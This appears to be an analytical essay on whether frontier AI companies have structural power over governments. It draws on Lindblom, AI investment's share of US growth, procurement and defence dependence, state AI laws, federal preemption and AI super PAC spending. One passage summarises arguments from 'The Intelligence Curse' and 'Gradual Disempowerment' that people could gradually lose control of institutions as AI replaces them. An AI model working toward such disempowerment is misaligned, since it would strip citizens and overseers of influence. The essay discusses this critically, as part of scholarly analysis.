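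In *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* (2014), Bell and Hindmoor explain the defeat by arguing that business power depends on how people perceive it and is not an objective condition. Two other studies help show where those perceptions came from. In *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*, Gilding, Merlot and colleagues found that newspaper stories leaned heavily against the tax and treated the interests of mining companies as those of the nation. According to *The power of hope* (2016), the government misjudged the small mining companies by expecting them to calculate what the tax would cost them. Industry leaders instead appealed to their hope of an extraordinary find and formed a common front within days.

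Business won even though the dispute drew intense public attention, which fits poorly with the simple version of Culpepper's rule. The case does fit Smith's finding that business needs the public behind it, since about half the public took the miners' side. It is weaker evidence for the power of belief, because the companies also paid for a large advertising campaign. A pluralist could say that they won in the ordinary way, by persuading voters, against a prime minister who had other troubles.

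### Users who would miss the service

Some companies can count on public support without much advertising. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) observe that Google and Facebook employ relatively few people and that nobody expects them to stop investing if a regulation goes against them. Politicians instead hesitate because millions of voters use these services every day and would be furious to lose them. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. It requires a large company that controls people's access to goods, services or information. Users must like the service as well as depend on it, since few people would defend a company they merely depend on, such as their electricity company, against a regulator.

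Platform power is largely automatic, like Lindblom's mechanism, although the punishment would come from annoyed users instead of lost jobs. Companies can also use it deliberately. When American cities proposed rules for Uber, the company often added a button to its app that let passengers send a protest to city hall.

Platform companies' power has failed in several places, and Culpepper and Thelen try to explain why systematically. In Denmark, unions shifted the debate about Uber to drivers who avoided the taxes that fund the welfare state. Their videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Danes responded as citizens more than as passengers, and Uber left in 2017 after parliament tightened the taxi law. Airbnb's problem was that its guests come from out of town and cannot vote there, so mayors could restrict it at little risk. The company took its case to the European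 Union, where many voters are also tourists.

Regulators who do not answer to voters are harder to influence. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but restricted package of internet services, and urged its users to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that the company was trying to turn a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and in 2016 it ruled against Free Basics.

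Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to develop the concept of platform power, so the cases illustrate it better than they test it. They still suggest that a chatbot company with millions of daily users might acquire platform power, provided that those users would find it hard to switch to a rival. A company that mainly sells its models to other businesses would have no such users to mobilize, though its customers might lobby on its behalf.

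A platform can also threaten to withdraw its service. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, describes how Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Google also threatened to withdraw its search engine, and in February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. The government softened the law and then passed it.

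### Lindblom's likely reply

Lindblom could accept nearly all of this and point out that governments depended on private investment in all these cases, even where they won. The Roosevelt administration worried about business confidence at the height of its popularity. The American government used its power over its banks to make them accept $125 billion in public money. Bank of England officials still thought that the country needed bank loans, and they defeated the banks by arguing that more capital would support lending and so would not trigger the punishment Lindblom described.

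In *The Political Power of Big Business*, Marsh (2014) likewise objects that Bell and Hindmoor give only a partial account of Lindblom's argument. Lindblom knew that governments have things large companies need.

The reply protects Lindblom's general claim but makes it less useful for explaining any particular dispute. The claim can't by itself explain why Paulson got his way with Wells Fargo while his British counterparts failed with HSBC. Explaining that difference also requires knowing how much each side needed the other.

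### Five questions to ask of any firm

The conditional view can be turned into a short checklist for judging how much power a particular company has over a particular government.

1. **Can the firm leave?** A mine can't, but the money for the next mine can, and so can a headquarters or an online service. It also matters whether the rule comes from a city, a country or a group of countries.
2. **Does it need this market?** Its share of revenue is a good start, along with any licences, staff, suppliers or government contracts that it could not find elsewhere.
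3. **Can rivals replace it?** The answer depends on how long replacement would take and what would go wrong in the meantime.
4. **Is the public watching, and whose side is it on?** Attention hurts a company that voters distrust and helps one whose service or jobs they want to keep.
5. **Do officials believe the threat?** Internal forecasts are the best evidence, especially if officials made them without relying on the company's own figures.

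With five conditions, it would be easy to explain any outcome afterwards. An analyst could say that a firm won because officials believed it, or lost because the public was watching. The checklist is a test only if the analyst answers its questions before looking at who won. This is usually possible for exit, need and replacement, because the facts exist before the dispute begins. Attention and belief can shift during the dispute, so the evidence for them must date from before the government's decision.

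## How far governments depend on frontier AI companies

The answers to those five questions depend on what a government wants from frontier AI companies. It may want economic growth, an advantage over rival countries, or tools and technical knowledge for its own agencies.

A government may be able to do without any one frontier AI company but not without the investment boom these companies have created together. On 6 November 2025, David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. But on 24 November he cited a newspaper estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and wrote: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards."

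### Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers

The term "AI companies" covers firms with different kinds of power. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), divides the industry into three overlapping groups. Hardware companies such as Nvidia design chips, which are manufactured mostly by Asian firms such as Taiwan's TSMC. Cloud companies own data centres and rent out computing, and the largest three (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) have 65 per cent of the world market. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the frontier models and rent most of their computing from the cloud companies. Google belongs to all three groups.

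Cloud companies do most of the spending, so the investment counted in GDP is often theirs rather than that of the company behind a famous chatbot. A finance minister worried about growth therefore has most reason to listen to cloud companies. A general who wants the best model has to deal with a developer, and a government that wants to hold back a rival country can do most through the chip makers.

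The groups also depend on one another. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. If OpenAI could not pay, several cloud companies would have less reason to build data centers.

### Investment and growth

Carpinelli and colleagues counted $245 billion of capital spending by eight large technology companies in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October for four of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) total as much as $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and much of it is spent abroad. Microsoft promised only that more than half of its $80 billion for the 2025 financial year would be spent in the United States.

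The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate had been 3.4 per cent. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision partly to the AI buildout. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in the same quarter, and finds that the two roughly cancelled out. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

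Investment can rise much more than output when much of the spending goes on imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre: $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $30 million because it measures only what the country itself produces. Statisticians subtract the $70 million of imports because the investment figure already includes them, not because they reduce American output.

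If the rest of the economy grows by $20 million, total growth is $50 million. An analyst who ignores imports will credit the data centre with $100 million of growth, twice the actual total, while one who subtracts them will credit it with $30 million, or 60 per cent. If the rest of the economy grows by $120 million instead, the data centre's share falls to 20 per cent.

Both effects help explain why economists' estimates of AI investment's share of American growth range from nearly all to almost none. Jason Furman of Harvard University calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025, when the rest of the economy was weak. He did not subtract imports. Gizmodo quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

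The definition of AI investment matters too, because the national accounts have no separate line for it. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), written for the bank ING, applies several definitions to the same data. The broadest includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a more recent calculation in *The Daily Spark* (2026) that does not subtract imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), from the Federal Reserve, accounts for imports, and Axios reports its results in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

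| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | About 35% (0.73 of 2.1 points) |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, computers and software | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% |
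| Knightley, computers and software | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Slok | Latest three quarters, as of November 2026 | No | 65% |

Even after imports are subtracted, a share of growth can mislead when growth is low. For the last quarter of 2025, Soto and colleagues estimated a contribution of 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. Growth in that quarter was only 0.2 per cent on the latest figures, so a contribution of 0.14 points is about 70 per cent of it.

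### What would disappear if the investment stopped

A government depends on AI investment only to the extent that growth would fall without it. If companies stopped building data centres, they would also stop importing servers, so figures net of imports are a better guide to the direct loss. By this standard Sacks's "half" looks too high. A third is more plausible for 2026, and the share may have been much lower in the third quarter.

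Even the net figures could be too high. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that the boom is drawing construction workers and other resources from elsewhere in the economy. Spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. If the boom ended, some of those workers would construct other buildings, though perhaps not soon enough to help an official facing an election.

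Finished data centres, however, add to GDP when they sell services to consumers or foreigners. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at advertised prices, and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If demand holds up, these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has. Because running costs are so far below rent, an unwelcome rule would probably rarely close an existing data centre. Its owners would keep it running and cancel the next one, like the owners of the food plants in the earlier example.

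Growth also depends on AI through share prices. A fall in share prices can reduce consumption even if it cancels no projects, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. Knightley reports that American households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which implies about $500 billion of extra spending, or $144 billion a year over the period (0.44 per cent of GDP).

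This calculation assumes AI caused the entire rise in wealth, which is generous. But economists usually state the effect of wealth as extra spending per year. If the 1.5 cents is a yearly figure, the $500 billion would recur every year and the effect would be more than three times as large.

Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stopped growing in 2026. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index between June and December would be enough to halt the growth in wealth, and stock markets fall that much fairly often. The lost GDP growth would be nearly as large as the whole net contribution of AI investment in the first quarter, so officials have at least as much reason to worry about share prices as about AI investment.

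The officials Lindblom described feared unemployment above all, but a data centre employs few people once it is built. In the figures Knightley cites, employers also blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 per cent of the total, though some may name AI to impress investors. The gains from shares go mostly to the richest fifth of households, who hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth. Baker points out that total wages, adjusted for inflation, rose only 0.6 per cent over the past year. Voters who gain little from the boom may not punish a government for putting it at risk, at least until a slump affects them.

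### National strategy

Governments also want frontier AI because they fear being without it when a rival has it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance and relies on private companies to win it. The government's part is to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and help American firms export. The plan also tells the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency, which suggests that the department does not own enough computing itself.

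The US military also relies on private companies for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which had not developed a frontier model of its own, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published that January, likewise proposed to build national strength by attracting and supporting private AI companies.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on international political economy to argue that states often have more to gain by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them. For example, the United States preferred to leave the internet in private hands and exploit it for intelligence rather than cooperate with other states to regulate it. A regulator who accepts this reasoning will hesitate over any rule that might slow a company down, even if the company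 would never leave and nobody would lose a job.

But national security also gives governments reasons to take control. In defence, they sometimes come close to ordering firms to invest, which Lindblom thought they could not do. The Defense Production Act lets an American president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others, and export controls let officials forbid sales that a company wants to make.

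Leaving the country is also harder for a frontier AI company than for a car maker. An American developer could hardly threaten to move its best models to China. It could move to a friendly country, but it would still need American chips, which the US government can withhold. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, treats chip controls as evidence that some states remain powerful, but warns that private firms still decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Officials will therefore listen to a strategically important company, but the company can't make much of a threat to leave.

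### Running agencies and understanding the technology

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed to deals that let agencies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for a dollar for the first year. Google offered its own for 47 cents. At those prices an agency has little reason not to try the chatbots, and the companies presumably hope it will come to need them.

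How much an agency depends on its supplier varies with the work. Staff who use a chatbot to tidy up letters could switch to another the next morning. But suppose a benefits office has built fifty automated procedures around one model, and its lawyers require two weeks of tests on each procedure before a new model can take over. With one testing team, the change would take nearly two years, even though the office could buy an equally good model immediately. Military units that handle secrets also have fewer alternatives, because fewer suppliers have clearance to run models on classified networks.

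Officials also depend on developers for knowledge. A bank regulator can demand a bank's accounts and employs people who know how to read them, which allowed Bank of England officials to reject the banks' warnings about lending. An AI regulator needs to know what an unreleased model can do, how much a safety test would cost and how long a delay would last, and the best-informed people usually work for the company. By mid-2026 the Trump administration had arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that companies took part voluntarily and that the benchmarking was secret.

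Governments also lack some information about how much AI contributes to economic growth. Carpinelli and colleagues complain that large cloud companies do not separate AI revenue from their other business, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that did not publish full accounts. A treasury that wanted to know how much a new rule would hurt the economy would therefore have to ask the firms subject to it.

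Reducing this dependence is fairly cheap compared with building a model. Governments can hire evaluators, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who speak up. Britain and the United States have both set up institutes that test models. The institutes still need access to models and to what developers know about them, but being able to check a company's claims puts officials in a much better position.

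### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

Sacks's remark about bailouts was a response to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025 that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Suppose lenders would charge a developer 9 per cent interest on a $10 billion loan because the company might fail. With a government guarantee, they might accept 5 per cent, which would save the developer $400 million a year and leave taxpayers with the risk.

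The reaction was hostile, and Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day Sacks ruled out a bailout, and Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. Attention then turned to a letter OpenAI had sent the White House in October, asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

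A pluralist could reasonably count this as a defeat for business, because one of the most prominent companies in the country floated an idea, people objected, and the government rejected it within a day. The case also fits Culpepper's view that public attention weakens business, since the word "bailout" has carried a stigma from 2008 onward.

It is less clear that the government would refuse a bailout if several AI companies were in trouble at once. Refusing OpenAI a particular favour was easy in November 2025, when the company was not failing and investors were eager to lend to the industry. In the same thread in which he refused a bailout, Sacks said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier. These are inducements in Lindblom's sense, and voters find them easier to accept than direct payments.

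### Competition, state help and shared aims

Competition is the best reason to doubt that any single developer has much power over a government. Sacks's five companies offer broadly similar products, so an agency that falls out with one can switch to another. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 would test this. A small technical lead also gives a developer less leverage if a rival is likely to match it within months. On the checklist, a model developer looks easier to replace than the makers of the most advanced chips, because TSMC's factories cost tens of billions of dollars and depend on skills that others have struggled to copy.

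Competition does much less to reduce governments' dependence on the industry as a whole. If five companies would all cancel data centres after the same tax increase, a treasury would find them no easier to defy than one. Lindblom and Block made the same point about business in general. Contracts and investments also tie the companies together. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it. Even if another developer took over a failed company's customers, the failed company's lenders, landlords and chip suppliers might still be cutting their spending.

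The companies also depend on governments for permits, land, connections to the electricity grid, export licences and public contracts. In 2025 the US Energy Department began offering them sites on federal land. A data centre that cannot get power for three years is a poor investment whatever the tax rate. A government that controls these things could ask for safety tests or public access in return. So far Washington has mostly used them to encourage construction, which may mean that officials think they have little leverage or simply that they want the data centres built.

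Lindblom's critics would argue that an official who already believes America must stay ahead of China will help AI companies whether or not he fears their displeasure. Tariffs show how hard it is to tell the two motives apart. Trump raised tariffs on a wide range of imports in 2025 but exempted many of the servers and parts that data centres need. According to the Cato Institute, these now enter almost free of tariffs. The economist Joseph Politano, quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), argued that the AI boom would be impossible if technology companies paid the tariffs that car makers and homebuilders pay, and that the administration did not want to "kill America's golden geese".

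The exemption is better evidence of dependence than a speech would be, because it went against a policy the president cared about. But car makers and homebuilders also invest, and they employ far more people than data centres do, so a general fear of losing investment cannot explain why AI did better. Rivalry with China, lobbying, or the lack of American factories that could supply the servers might explain it, and more than one of these probably contributed.

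### If governments came to need their citizens less

Lindblom's officials fear their voters. Two works from 2025 consider what might happen if AI gave governments less reason to.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Rulers who can live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and many oil states have treated their citizens badly. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most of the work, states and companies would get their income from AI and have the same weak incentive to invest in people.

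*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human beings partly because they cannot run without human workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less need to respond to them, so people could lose control even if no AI system rebels. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the state, which can then make rules that speed up the replacement.

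Both arguments go well beyond present evidence. Individual income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the federal government depends mainly on people's earnings. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Voters who keep the power to remove a government can make it share AI revenue even if it no longer needs their labour. Drago and Laine know this, and they want stronger democratic institutions before the revenue arrives. They worry that people may lose their economic leverage first and then find their political rights harder to defend.

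In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He classifies society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. He also suggests that a government could restrict the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones.

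Under such a restriction, the benefits office could keep its fifty procedures, but investors who had paid for data centres in the expectation of better models would lose a great deal, and so might people whose spending relied on the value of their shares. Operational dependence is therefore a weaker argument against restraint than it appears, and most of the economic resistance would come from people who depend on the investment boom.

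### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful new evidence on growth would be an official count of AI investment that separates American from imported content and shows which companies paid for it. Economists would also need to study what happens in places where companies cancel data centres. If local builders soon find other work and other firms start projects they had postponed, governments depend on the boom less than its share of growth suggests.

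The government could publish how much of its agencies' AI work runs on each supplier's models and how long it took to replace those models in a real trial. It could also record how often its evaluators disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Frequent, well-founded disagreement would be a good sign that officials no longer rely on the companies to tell them what the models can do.

Officials' motives are harder to establish, but comparing how they treat the three kinds of company is one way to test them. If officials mainly fear for growth, they should treat cloud companies most generously, because those companies do the investing, and should grant them fewer favours when their spending falls. If officials mainly care about China, they should treat a leading developer well even if it builds no infrastructure. Internal forecasts and drafts from before the tariff exemption would also help,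 especially if they show whether anyone at the Treasury estimated the harm to growth.

A government that hopes for investment may be as accommodating as one that fears losing it. *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) attributes much of America's lead in growth to AI investment, of which Europe has had little. Yet in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems in its own AI Act, and one of its stated aims was to make Europe more competitive. Brandenburg also had no Tesla factory when it began making room for one.

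## Whether AI companies shape their rules through dependence or through spending

California already has the AI investment that other governments hope to attract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and the state's income tax revenue depends heavily on high earners whose pay rises and falls with technology share prices. California is therefore a good place to test whether officials defer to frontier AI companies for fear of losing them.

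The history of American frontier AI rules since 2024 may help distinguish this kind of deference from the effects of lobbying and campaign money. If the companies' influence persists when they spend nothing, or if officials themselves worry about losing investment, that points to structural power, whereas outcomes that follow the companies' money or their access to officials point to instrumental power.

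### California's first attempt

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that frontier AI should be regulated by the federal government and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage developers from releasing models that others could modify. OpenAI also warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters. He was right about the law,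 but California would still lose income tax from any engineers who moved away.

Anthropic asked for changes instead of opposing the bill outright. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company, xAI, would have had to comply. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

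Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size, so it would miss dangerous small models and burden large ones even in harmless uses. He could have written this message because he feared losing investment or simply because he thought the bill was badly designed. He could also have been responding to lobbying, since he had heard from companies, investors and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

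### The moratorium and SB 53

Several large companies then asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) describes a letter in which more than 30 California legislators from both parties objected that the ban threatened public safety and state sovereignty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium.

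In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which states would have had to give up if they kept regulating. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, since even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The vote was still a heavy defeat for a measure that most of the largest AI companies wanted.

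Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, after a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended more transparency. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a provision for independent audits before passing it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of compliance with state rules, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it a year after his veto and said that California could protect the public while its AI industry continued to thrive.

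A hypothetical example shows why a governor might accept one bill and not the other. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a new model that will bring in $1 billion a quarter. Writing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as SB 53 requires, might cost $10 million, or 0.5 per cent of the project. No board would cancel the model over that, so SB 53 resembles the cheap food tests in the earlier example, which cut profits but stopped no plants. A lawsuit that delayed the release by three months would postpone $1 billion of revenue, and a rival might take the customers in the meantime.

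Lindblom's theory predicts that officials will remove the most expensive duties first. The theory that lobbyists write the amendments predicts the same, because companies complain most about the most expensive duties. This pattern therefore can't show which theory is right.

### A presidential order against state laws

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) recounts that House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, and *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) also describes the effort. President Trump supported it by claiming that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. Of the statements in this history,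 his comes closest to the fear Lindblom described. Republicans still left the provision out of the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some of their federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

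Trump may have meant what he said about investment, but he had other reasons to help AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, and several of Trump's advisers had come from technology investing. The influence of donors and friends is therefore a rival to the structural explanation of the order.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

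New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. Investors and trade groups warned that the law would drive AI work out of the state. Alex Bores, the assembly member who co-wrote it, replied that no company had an economic reason to give up New York's customers.

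Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act about a week after Trump's order, having negotiated amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. She kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's. She said the changes were meant to create a common benchmark with California, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. A common benchmark reduces what a company can gain by moving between the two states, which is why reformers in the 1920s drafted model laws for many states at once. But Hochul achieved it mostly by lowering New York's requirements to California's level, as the companies preferred.

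Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws but, by contrast, adds a requirement that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies could still argue for a single federal standard, but they could hardly complain that a third state had wholly different rules. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state did not risk losing one.

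Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, not frontier models. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Polis had worried about the original act's effect on innovation when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have strengthened a doubt he already had. Still, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that most states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

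### Where federal preemption stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. In March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, and no court has settled the matter.

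In Congress, preemption became part of a bargain. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The reason she gave was unrelated to investment. She wrote that she was moved by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual ability in cyberattack and defence.

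Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, paired a three-year block on some state laws with new duties for companies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists published safety plans, incident reports and third-party audits among these duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

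Obernolte and his co-sponsors introduced the next version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the Act would displace. The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws.

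In exchange, the companies would face stronger federal rules than any state has adopted. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company that only wanted less regulation would have little reason to prefer this bill to SB 53. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte justifies the bill as a way to prevent catastrophes without undermining American innovation.

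On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would remove most of what companies hoped to gain from preemption. Democrats take over the House in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senate talks had already run into disagreements over how far to go.

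### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. This was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

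These sums are small for such companies, and it is hard to tell why they have grown. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, so the companies have had more to lobby about. They may also be spending more because they are getting what they want, or because officials have become less willing to protect their interests without being lobbied.

Far more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and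 the Brockmans gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was over Bores, an author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a nominee who opposed regulation.

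Sataua also lists the closest races in November, some of which appear here with the primary.

| Race | Candidate | AI network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | Public First, about $15 million for; Leading the Future, $8.1 million against | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee, $4.8 million for | Lost |
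| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 for | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 for | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 for | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 for | Won |

The networks' wins in safe seats are weak evidence of influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency committees raise their success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are certain to win. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the two industries together and reports that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the combined spending came from crypto,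 so the count is weaker evidence about AI.

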